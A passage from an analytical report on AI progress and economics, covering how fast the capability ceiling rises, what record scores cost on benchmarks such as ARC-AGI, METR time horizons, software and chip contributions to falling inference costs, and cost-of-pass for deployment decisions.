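| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 (−0.61 to +1.45) |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 (−0.16 to +1.75) |
| 13-month windows | March 2026 to July 2026 | −0.48 (−1.45 to +0.62) |

These data can't distinguish a rise from a fall. Two estimates are increases, one is a decrease, and every interval includes zero. The November 2026 version of the paper therefore withdraws the first version's per-task result.

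The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier, so they neither support nor contradict the estimate of 13 times a year. A useful per-task index would need new token counts every month, for the models that set record-low costs as well as the popular ones.

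## How fast the ceiling rises and what a record score costs

The rates so far all concern scores that models have already reached. Progress also raises the ceiling, but the speed of that rise is harder to measure than a fall in cost. An analyst can show that a score has become cheaper by comparing two systems that reached it at different prices. Showing that the ceiling has risen requires a benchmark that still challenges the best systems, and testers have to spend as much on running those systems as the systems can use.

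### Why published records understate the ceiling

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as ARC-AGI-1 has, and after that they can show only falling costs.

A record also depends on the largest budget anyone has tried. GPT-6 Astra might have scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with ten times the money, so its published score is only a lower bound on what it can do. Some records may not even appear on a leaderboard. ARC Prize limits its leaderboard to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would exclude Astra's result because it cost more than $20,000.

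Developers also keep some models private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, publishes its regular measurements only for public ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes one estimate that was published, a 1.9-fold speed-up in progress on Anthropic's own capability index. METR is uncertain about the cause.

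### A scale built from 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids saturation by merging 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty by comparing the results of models tested on several of them, and a model earns a higher index value by doing well on the harder ones. As in Zhu's capability scale, the logit of a model's expected score on a benchmark is a(E − d), where E is now the model's index value and a and d are still the benchmark's steepness and difficulty.

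In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium effort scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, which suggests that FrontierMath is the harder test.

Links like this one let us compare models that share no useful test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a middling model scores 88%. On a hard test, the middling model scores 12% and a new model scores 50%. Each gap is about 2 logits, so if a is 0.1 for both tests, each is worth 20 index points, and the new model is 40 points above the old one. Comparing the old and new models directly on either test would be nearly useless, because the new model should score 98% on the easy test and the old one 2% on the hard test.

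The scale has no natural zero or unit, so both are set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort at 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable. That five-point gain took about two months, compared with about four at the trend rate, but one jump is too little to establish a new trend. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically.

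How much 14 points raise a score depends on the benchmark's slope, a. If a is 0.2, they add 2.8 logits and raise a score of 20% to 80%, but if a is 0.05, they raise it to only 33%. For this reason, Epoch AI expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly. A high index value doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

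Epoch AI lists a model's effort settings separately but doesn't adjust the index for cost. The index's yearly rise combines better technology (γ in the logit equation) with bigger budgets (βs), and the two can't be separated from the index alone.

Results from Artificial Analysis suggest that budgets still matter. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra had scored 57 at max effort for $6.24 per task. If both results come from the same version of the index, as their token counts and prices suggest, scoring eight points higher cost 4.3 times as much per task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than Anthropic charged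 for the previous version or OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra. Fable still cost more to run because it wrote 275 million tokens over the whole index, about five times as many as Astra.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the ceiling in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. The model itself usually finishes several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

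1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
2. The model attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the chance of success is 50%.

With task length on a log scale, the curve is P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where P is the chance of success, t is task length, h is the time horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour task.

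These are averages over many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, which is fairly close to the reported rate given that the endpoints come from different sets of tasks.

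METR needed harder tasks because models were outgrowing the old ones, so in January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that collection are unreliable. Extending the scale is slow because two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

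The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, so the ratio between old and new models' horizons stays the same. The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length, for example because METR hired better people for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

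Time horizons depend on the token budget, and METR aims to show the best a model can do, whatever the cost. The trend therefore describes the ceiling, and forecasters can't use it to estimate what a 27-hour task would cost.

### Record costs rise by a factor of 3 to 18 a year

For GPQA Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified, Gundlach and colleagues plotted the cost of running the benchmark on the best-scoring model at each date. That cost rose roughly exponentially, by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, which compounds to a factor of about 6 to almost 100 over the study's 19 months. The range is wide partly because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark, so one expensive release can change a rate considerably.

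Gundlach and colleagues expect rising record costs to affect more than the bill for testing. Developing the next model may also become slower and more expensive, because reinforcement learning trains a model on a great many of its own attempts at tasks. Many consumers can use the best models today, but if record costs keep rising, the best results may be available only to organisations with large budgets. Independent testers already face this problem, because a single run of SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars with some models.

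### An ARC-AGI score that fell from $4,560 to two cents

OpenAI's o3 set a record that shows both movements on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles from the benchmark. The model sampled either six or 1,024 answers to each puzzle.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
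| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max effort | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The larger run used 57 million tokens per puzzle, about 170 times as many as the smaller one. The score rose by 12 points, or 0.81 logits, so each tenfold increase in spending added about 0.36 logits. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so the record run cost roughly 900 times as much as human work.

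The $4,560 figure is an estimate because OpenAI never released the version that ARC Prize tested. ARC Prize now applies the price of a later model, o3-pro, at $80 per million tokens. It previously used the price of o1-pro, which put the cost at around $30,000 per task, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. Gundlach and colleagues cite about $3,000 for the same run, a tenth of the o1-pro estimate.

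The cost today is much less uncertain. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a small model anyone can download scored 89.0% at two cents per task. The cost per task fell from $4,560 to two cents in 19 months, a factor of about 230,000, which is equivalent to a factor of about 2,100 per year. It went from 900 times the human price to 1/250 of it.

That annual factor is more than twice the highest published rate, mostly because o3 spent so much to set the record. The DeepSeek model also beats o3's cheaper result of 75.7%, and the cost of reaching that score fell from $26 to at most two cents, a factor of at least 1,300, or about 86 a year. The rest of the larger factor comes from the 1,018 additional samples that o3 needed for its last 12 points. That extra cost disappeared once a better model could reach the same score without them.

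Familiarity with the puzzles may also have helped. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, so developers have had years to train on similar material. OpenAI had trained even the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. However, the DeepSeek model also scored 61.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, at four cents per task. ARC Prize had expected that o3 might score below 30% on that benchmark, even with heavy spending.

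The expensive records are now on ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the series, where Astra's score of 62.7% cost ARC Prize $26,098. Someone who follows only the latest test will see high costs every year, even though each older test becomes cheap.

### Is high spending a lasting burden?

Toby Ord argues that AI progress increasingly depends on costs that users have to pay every time they use a model. Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over all their users. But Ord believes that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of every task.

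Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply by Jean-Stanislas Denain, sets out the evidence that Ord uses. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model, it published two charts of scores on AIME. Spending 100 times as much computation on answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much on reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. In logits, the gains are 2.77 and 1.37, so the training line is half as steep. Matching the larger gain through training would take another factor of 100, or about 10,000 in total. (On a straight line in percentage points, the factor would be only about 4,000.)

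Ord's other argument, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, is about AI agents. Ord divides the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon, which gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage. Ord read the figures from a METR chart of time horizon against spending, on which a human engineer costs $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40.

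The hourly cost was much higher near the limit of a model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The shorter task cost about $10 in total and the longer one $240, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, and failed half the time. Ord concludes that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable spending, and that practical use will fall increasingly far behind it.

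These hourly costs are probably too high. As Ord notes, METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from those of o1, an expensive model. The calculation also divides a spending cap by the time horizon, and the cap has to be high enough to cover long tasks, because occasional successes on them raise the horizon. In METR's published data, GPT-5's successful attempts at one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29. For recent leading models, successful attempts at tasks near the time horizon cost roughly 3% as much as human work, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Those figures may be too low, since models probably succeed more often on tasks they can do cheaply.

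Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely through longer outputs, and that those tasks are expensive at first. Its main objection is that the expense doesn't last. Ord compared only models that were among the best available when they came out, so the comparison cannot show how cheap the same ability became later.

In the reply's example from FrontierMath, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but cost fell only threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. At that rate, cost would fall about fivefold in a full year, which is at the lower end of Epoch AI's general estimate of 5 to 10. Under that estimate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would cost between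 $500 and $2,000 two years later.

Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the computation axes, and training methods have probably improved since o1. In one comparison, a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from additional computation as an older one, although the comparison was at a much smaller scale than o1.

Much of the dispute disappears once the claims are sorted by what they measure.

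| Claim | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ord: agents cost more per hour on longer tasks | Cost at the limit of each new model's ability |
| Gundlach and colleagues: costs rise by a factor of 3 to 18 a year | Record cost |
| Epoch AI: costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year | Cost at fixed accuracy |
| Epoch AI: FrontierMath costs fell threefold in eight months | Cost at fixed accuracy |
| Ord: training needs 10,000 times the computation to match 100 times the reasoning | The cost of raising the ceiling through training |

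The delay before a new ability becomes affordable can grow even while every individual ability gets cheaper. Suppose record costs rise by a factor of 3 a year and the cost of any fixed score falls by a factor of 10. Next year's record will initially cost three times as much as this year's, so it will take ln 3/ln 10 = 0.48 years longer to come within a given budget. Affordable ability then advances at 1/1.48, or 68%, of the ceiling's speed. With the least favourable published rates, a rise by a factor of 18 and a fall by a factor of 5, each year's record takes 1.8 years longer than the last, and affordable ability advances at only 36% of the ceiling's speed. Epoch AI's claim that no particular ability stays expensive would then be compatible with Ord's claim that practical use falls further behind the records, and both would be right.

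They still disagree about how fast the cost of long tasks will fall. Epoch AI concedes that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that a model may need some minimum size to work well as an agent. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1 consist of self-contained problems, so the falling cost of solving them is weak evidence about the cost of jobs that take a person several days.

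It is also unclear whether the ceiling will rise more slowly once budgets stop growing. Ord expects progress from additional computation to weaken substantially. It has not weakened yet, judging by METR's 3.6-month doubling time and the latest values of the Epoch Capabilities Index. But neither measure holds spending constant, and Fable 5.2's top score on Artificial Analysis' index came at a much higher cost, so these records don't show how fast the ceiling would rise on a flat budget.

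## What lowers the cost and how far the fall can be projected

Past rates are a good guide to future costs only if the causes of the fall persist. The cost of a task is the product of four factors:

cost per task = tokens used × computation per token × price of computation × seller's markup

The markup is the price divided by the seller's cost, so a seller that breaks even has a markup of 1. Computation means time on a given chip, because some software reduces the chip's idle time without reducing the arithmetic. Suppose a new model writes half as many tokens, needs a third of the computation per token, and runs on chips with 1.5 times the performance per dollar. The cost of a task falls by a factor of 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9. If the seller also cuts its markup from 2 to 1, the price falls by a factor of 18, but the seller can't repeat that cut the next year without losing money.

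PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) also multiplies by the expected number of attempts, which matters when someone has to repeat failed work.

### Fewer tokens and less computation for each

Developers can train models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI's example is Anthropic, which made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning, though this may require larger models, which need more computation per token. Token use can therefore fall while computation per token rises, as on FrontierMath, where token use fell 8.6-fold but cost fell only threefold.

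Computation per token depends mainly on a model's active parameters, the stored numbers it uses to produce each token. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) explain that both the arithmetic and the data a chip must fetch from memory grow in proportion to the number of active parameters. Developers can reduce this number by training a small model on far more text than they once thought worthwhile, or by training it to imitate the outputs of a larger model (distillation). They can also build a mixture of experts, a model with many sub-networks that uses only a few of them for each token.

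The mixture-of-experts design seems to help mainly at higher scores. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, mixture-of-experts models made up much of the frontier at moderate and high cost, while ordinary "dense" models were cheapest at the lowest scores and levelled off at about 60% correct. They suggest that each expert needs a minimum size. But the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their lead.

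Serving software lowers the cost of running a model of a given size. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely. Appenzeller expected that going from 16 to 4 bits per number would improve performance at least fourfold.

In Appenzeller's price series, the model that matched GPT-3's score three years later cost a thousandth as much and had about 3 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The number of parameters fell about 58-fold, so the price per parameter fell about 17-fold (1,000/58). Measured in logs, smaller models account for roughly 59% of the fall in price, and chips, serving software, quantization and markups together account for the rest.

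In their 2025 analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found that input token prices were falling almost twice as fast as output token prices. Most of the cost of running a reasoning model comes from output, so that cost falls more slowly than an average of the two prices would suggest.

### Chips improve more slowly, and rents can rise

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar on newly purchased AI chips rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them, so popular chips count for more. The 49% is adjusted for inflation, but token prices are not. Without that adjustment, performance per dollar rose by 45% a year, which means the same computation gets 31% cheaper each year.

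Hardware performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. The estimate uses each chip's specified peak performance, which real workloads may not reach. It also adjusts for numerical precision, so any saving from quantization counts as software progress.

Many AI companies rent chips, and rents can rise while new chips offer better value. Recent rents don't establish a trend in either direction. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% on October 1, 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). In mid-November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply, but soon afterwards The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden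 oversupply. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) found that rents for the two Blackwell models moved in opposite directions in the same week, with the B200 rising to $9.52 an hour and the B300 falling to $10.85.

### Software progress of about three times a year

Sellers rarely publish how much computation a task takes, so Gundlach and colleagues infer software progress from prices. They use open-weight models, which anyone can host, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of running them. The regression of cost on score and date shows cost falling by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. To remove a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, they multiply these factors by 0.7, which leaves 3.2 and 3.3 as the estimates of software progress. SWE-bench Verified has no estimate because almost all the models tested on it were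 closed.

This estimate covers both the number of tokens and the computation per token, because the regression uses the cost of running the whole benchmark. The paper attributes the faster fall among closed models to competition. In the table below, the remainder is the rate for all undominated models divided by the rate for open-weight ones.

| Benchmark | Software | Chips | Remainder | Total annual factor |
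|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.2 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 5.3 |
| AIME | 3.3 | 1.43 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

The remainder is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion about competition. It differs greatly between the benchmarks, and the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap on both. Closed models may also have gained more from better training in mathematics, which would be technical progress.

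Gundlach and colleagues may have made a mistake in their hardware correction. They divide by 1.43, which corresponds to a 30% yearly fall in cost, but the title of the Epoch AI study they cite refers to a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which is a fall in cost of only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 instead would raise the software estimates to 3.5 and 3.6 times a year. But Epoch AI's newer figure of 45% implies a divisor of 1.45, almost the same as the one they used. The correction would need to be larger if hosts had moved quickly to Blackwell chips. If their hardware's performance per dollar doubled each year, software progress would be only 2.3 times a year.

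The 90% intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, this means software could halve the cost anywhere from every 4 months to every 19 months. These intervals are too narrow because they are the original regression intervals multiplied by 0.7, with no allowance for uncertainty about hardware or markups. When all open-weight models are included, not just the undominated ones, the factors drop to 0.85 and 1.9. A factor of 0.85 would mean that costs rose slightly.

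The regressions in the 2025 analysis, which found a rate of 3 to 4 times a year, give some independent support. They needed no hardware correction because they compared the prices of old and new models at roughly the same date, when hosts could run them all on the same hardware. Energy use gives weaker support. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 3.1-fold efficiency gain, after controlling for hardware, as similar to their result, but that gain covers the two years from 2023 to 2025, so it is a factor of only 1.8 a year. Three times a year is a reasonable central estimate, with anything from 1.5 to 7 still plausible.

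### Whether open-weight prices sit near cost

Hosts charge quite different prices for the same open-weight model. Gundlach and colleagues found that a model's developer often charges more than other hosts, perhaps because customers trust it more, and that hosts charge extra for speed. Using the lowest price avoids some of these markups, but that price could be below the host's cost.

Two Chinese developers of open-weight models show that prices can be too low. gu-log's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a blog post relaying work by a chip research firm, puts MiniMax's gross margin at −25%, meaning it spent $1.25 on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. It also reports that Zhipu raised prices by 30% in February 2026 and still sold out, so its old price was below what customers would pay. These figures cover only two developers, and another host may have offered the lowest price for their models.

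The estimated rate is wrong only if the ratio of hosts' prices to their costs changed over the study's 19 months. If that ratio halved, competition lowered prices by a factor of 1.55 a year, and software progress on GPQA Diamond was 2.1 times a year instead of 3.2. If hosts began with deep discounts and later withdrew them, software progress was faster than 3.2 times a year. Nobody has published hosts' costs over time, so the size and direction of this error are unknown.

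### Do losses make prices fall faster than costs?

Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article about the 13-fold annual fall, objected that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss. Prices may therefore be falling partly because companies subsidise their users, and a curve that included the losses would be flatter.

Subsidies can explain falling prices only if they grow. If a company always charges half its costs, its prices fall exactly as fast as its costs. If sellers instead went from breaking even to charging half their costs over three years, their prices would fall by an additional factor of 2, or 1.26 a year. A 13-fold annual fall in price would then correspond to a 10-fold annual fall in cost. Subsidies would have to grow enormously every year to explain most of the 13-fold rate.

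Anthropic's margins, by contrast, rose from −94% in 2024 to about +40% in 2025, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026). A margin m corresponds to a markup of 1/(1 − m), so Anthropic's markup rose from 0.52 to 1.67, a factor of 3.2. If the price of a given capability fell tenfold in that time, the cost of supplying it fell about 32-fold. This estimate is rough because company-wide margins also improve when chips sit idle less often or customers switch to more profitable products. Axios adds that AI companies get discounted computation through partnerships, so part of the subsidy may come from suppliers and not appear in these margins.

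According to Sacra's account of Anthropic's filing, the company had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.86 billion on computation and infrastructure. Even if all that spending had gone on serving customers, 42% of revenue would have been left for other expenses. Sacra cautions that this is not a gross margin, because the spending also covers other work. It is also not the profit on each token. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticizes the filing for omitting how much Anthropic pays each of them. But given these figures, Anthropic is unlikely to be selling its models, on average, for less than the cost of the computation needed to run them.

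Some customers do get subsidised AI from resellers. The Information reported that Cursor, a coding tool that relies heavily on other companies' models, had a gross margin of −23% in the quarter ending January 2026, so its users paid less than their usage cost. The studies of falling costs use model providers' list prices, so this subsidy doesn't affect their results.

### Shortages squeeze margins more than they raise prices

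Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computation and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. The company mainly blamed about $5 billion of short-term computation, which "currently costs significantly more" than computation under its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI also missed its 46% margin target in 2025, largely because it had to buy expensive computation at the last minute, according to a report relayed in MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers*.

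Anthropic did not raise prices across the board to cover the higher costs. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is 3% of revenue, far less than the 47% quarterly fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score. Customers get most of that fall by switching to a better or smaller model, and the seller's revenue need not drop if they then buy more.

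EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) found that the average price per token was 39% lower than in October, while chip rents rose. The average gives more weight to popular models, so it could have fallen because customers moved to cheaper ones. The rent increases so far are small next to software progress, which, at 3.2 times a year, offsets a 20% rise in about two months.

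### How a higher ceiling lowers later costs

An expensive record-setting model can make later models cheaper. Epoch AI explains that once a leading model can produce good reasoning, developers can train smaller models to imitate it. Suppose a record-setting model costs $10 per task, and its developer spends $1 million using it to generate 100,000 worked solutions. If a small model trained on them can do the same task for 10 cents, each use saves $9.90. The savings cover the $1 million after about 101,000 tasks, not counting the cost of training the small model.

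This probably helps to explain why newly reached scores get cheaper fastest. The early premium that Roodman and Bye propose is probably not the main cause, because margins look too small. If the rate of decline slows evenly over the first two years, cost falls about 350-fold in that time, compared with 22-fold at the later rate of 4.7 times a year. A shrinking markup could account for that difference only if sellers initially charged 16 times their costs, a margin of 94%. Distillation more plausibly explains much of the difference, since small models have the most to learn soon after a larger model sets a record.

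The rate of 4.7 a year for two-year-old scores also almost equals the open-weight rates of 4.6 and 4.7. We would expect this if early premiums and the easiest gains from distillation run out, leaving ordinary progress in software and chips. But the studies cover different benchmarks and periods, so the match may be a coincidence.

The logit equation does not capture this connection. When a developer spends ten times as much to set a record, the gain counts as an effect of spending. When a small model trained on the record-setting model's outputs appears a year later, its gain counts as better technology, even though the small model might not exist without the earlier spending. The split is still correct as accounting, but it doesn't show what would have happened if budgets had stayed flat.

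Cheaper tokens may also raise the next ceiling, because they let developers do more reinforcement learning for the same money. If the ceiling stopped rising, costs would keep falling for a while as small models caught up with the last record and chips improved, but forecasters should not assume that they would keep falling 13-fold a year.

### Limits and past forecasts

However concisely a model reasons, it still has to read the question and write an answer, which limits how much it can save by using fewer tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna answers a GPQA Diamond question for about $0.0004. If the question is 250 tokens long, reading it costs $0.00005 at Luna's listed price, so shorter answers alone can't reduce the cost by more than a factor of 8. Tasks that now take millions of tokens have much more room for savings.

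Some ways of reducing computation per token have limits. Once a model's numbers are stored in 4 bits, their size can be halved only twice more. A capable agent probably also needs a minimum model size, though nobody knows what it is. Distillation, unlike improvements in serving software, requires a stronger model to learn from.

Improvements in chips lower the price of computation by a factor of 1.45 a year. They have no obvious limit in the next few years, but they contribute much less than improvements in software.

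**Markup.** Competition can't keep pushing prices down once they reach cost. Cutting a 40% margin to zero would produce a one-time price drop of 40%. Margins could also rise. According to MBI Deep Dives, OpenAI expects its margin on running models to reach 52% to 67% within five years. An increase from 40% to 67% over five years would raise prices relative to costs by about 13% a year, which would only slightly slow a severalfold annual decline in prices.

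The best-known forecast has held up fairly well. In November 2024, Appenzeller estimated that costs were falling tenfold a year and warned that the rate might slow. Roodman's average annual fall since 2023 is 13-fold. But tenfold a year was too fast for the old score in Appenzeller's main example. Models with that score cost $0.06 per million tokens, and a tenfold annual fall would have cut the price to about $0.003 by March 2026. The best-value models that Du found on sale that month cost $0.01. If one of them matches the old score, the price fell sixfold in 16 months, or about fourfold a year.

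Predictions of an imminent slowdown have been less accurate. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues thought the overall trend was already slowing towards the open-weight rate, but the cost of reaching FrontierMath scores dropped sharply in mid-2026. Axios warned in a March 2026 headline that cheap AI might not last, but by August Martindale (2026) was describing "crashing token prices" in *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. However, Zhu's market-wide index was flat for the first seven months of 2026, which does fit a slowdown.

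For an established score, the most defensible projection combines software and chips and assumes a constant markup. With gains of 3.2 times a year from software and 1.45 times a year from chips, cost falls about 475-fold in four years. Using the ends of the GPQA Diamond interval for software gives a range from 25-fold to about 9,000-fold. Using either end of Epoch AI's interval for chips changes the central result by less than a factor of 2, so better evidence on software would narrow the projection far more than better evidence on hardware.

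## Forecasting deployment

A firm has a financial reason to give a task to an AI system once an acceptable result costs less than a person would charge. The highest accuracy available at any cost determines when a system can first do the task, and how fast the cost of a given score falls determines how much longer the firm must wait before using the system saves money. Accuracy also affects the cost of an acceptable result, which includes the failed attempts and the work of identifying them.

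### The cost of a correct answer

Erol and colleagues call the expected cost of one correct answer the cost-of-pass. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get a correct answer. Therefore:

cost-of-pass = c/p

A ten-cent attempt that works one time in four has a cost-of-pass of 40 cents. For each problem, they then take the cheapest option among all the models and a human expert who charges *W*:

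frontier cost-of-pass = min(c₁/p₁, c₂/p₂, …, W)

If no model can solve a problem, the minimum cost is W, the cost of paying an expert to solve it, so a problem that later becomes solvable by a model has a finite starting cost. W is calculated by multiplying a typical hourly rate by a typical solving time. For example, a GPQA Diamond question that takes an expert 35 minutes at $100 an hour costs about $58. This calculation assumes that the expert is always right.

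The study covered ten models, with eight attempts at each of up to 128 problems per test. In the last column below, the expert takes over any problem on which the model would cost more than the expert.

| Test | Expert's time per question | Expert's price | Lowest average cost using one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 2–3 seconds | $0.02 | $0.00005 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 3.7 minutes | $3.50 | $0.11 |
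| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 12 minutes | $12 | $0.21 |
| AIME 2024 | 12 minutes | $20 | $2.03 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35 minutes | $58 | $8.07 |

From May 2024 to February 2025, the frontier cost-of-pass halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME, equivalent to falling by factors of about 25 and 3.2 per year. On the easy tests, the cost dropped sharply when the first models arrived and then levelled off. The newest model in the data is o3-mini, so these results are dated.

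The halving times apply only to the part of the cost above a fixed floor. Erol and colleagues fitted a curve of the form ae^(−bt) + k, where k is the floor, and calculated the halving time of the first term. If the cost starts at $20 and the floor is $4, the cost falls to $12 after one halving time and never goes below $4.

The AIME result is also weak evidence about falling prices. An attempt by o3-mini, the best model on this measure, cost about two cents, yet its average cost per problem was $2.03. The difference is consistent with o3-mini never solving three of the 30 problems, since paying the expert $20 for each of those adds $2.00 to the average. Cheaper tokens could therefore have saved only the remaining three cents. Most of the measured fall must have come from a rise in the ceiling, as models solved problems that earlier ones couldn't. On these short problems, a model that could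 find the answer was nearly always cheaper than the expert from the start.

### Retries that don't help and guesses that seem to

The formula c/p relies on attempts being independent, and a buyer who knows only a model's average success rate can easily misjudge the cost. METR's results for GPT-5 showed that a model may always solve a third of the tasks, never solve another third, and have mixed results on the rest. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and the mixed tasks succeed half the time. The average success rate is then 50%, which suggests a cost of $20 per success. The actual cost is $10 for the tasks the model always solves and $20 for the mixed tasks, and the buyer could retry forever on the tasks it never solves. Erol and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the cost separately for each problem, but their eight attempts per problem are too few to detect rare successes reliably. A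 model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts about two times in three, and the problem is then counted as one it can't solve.

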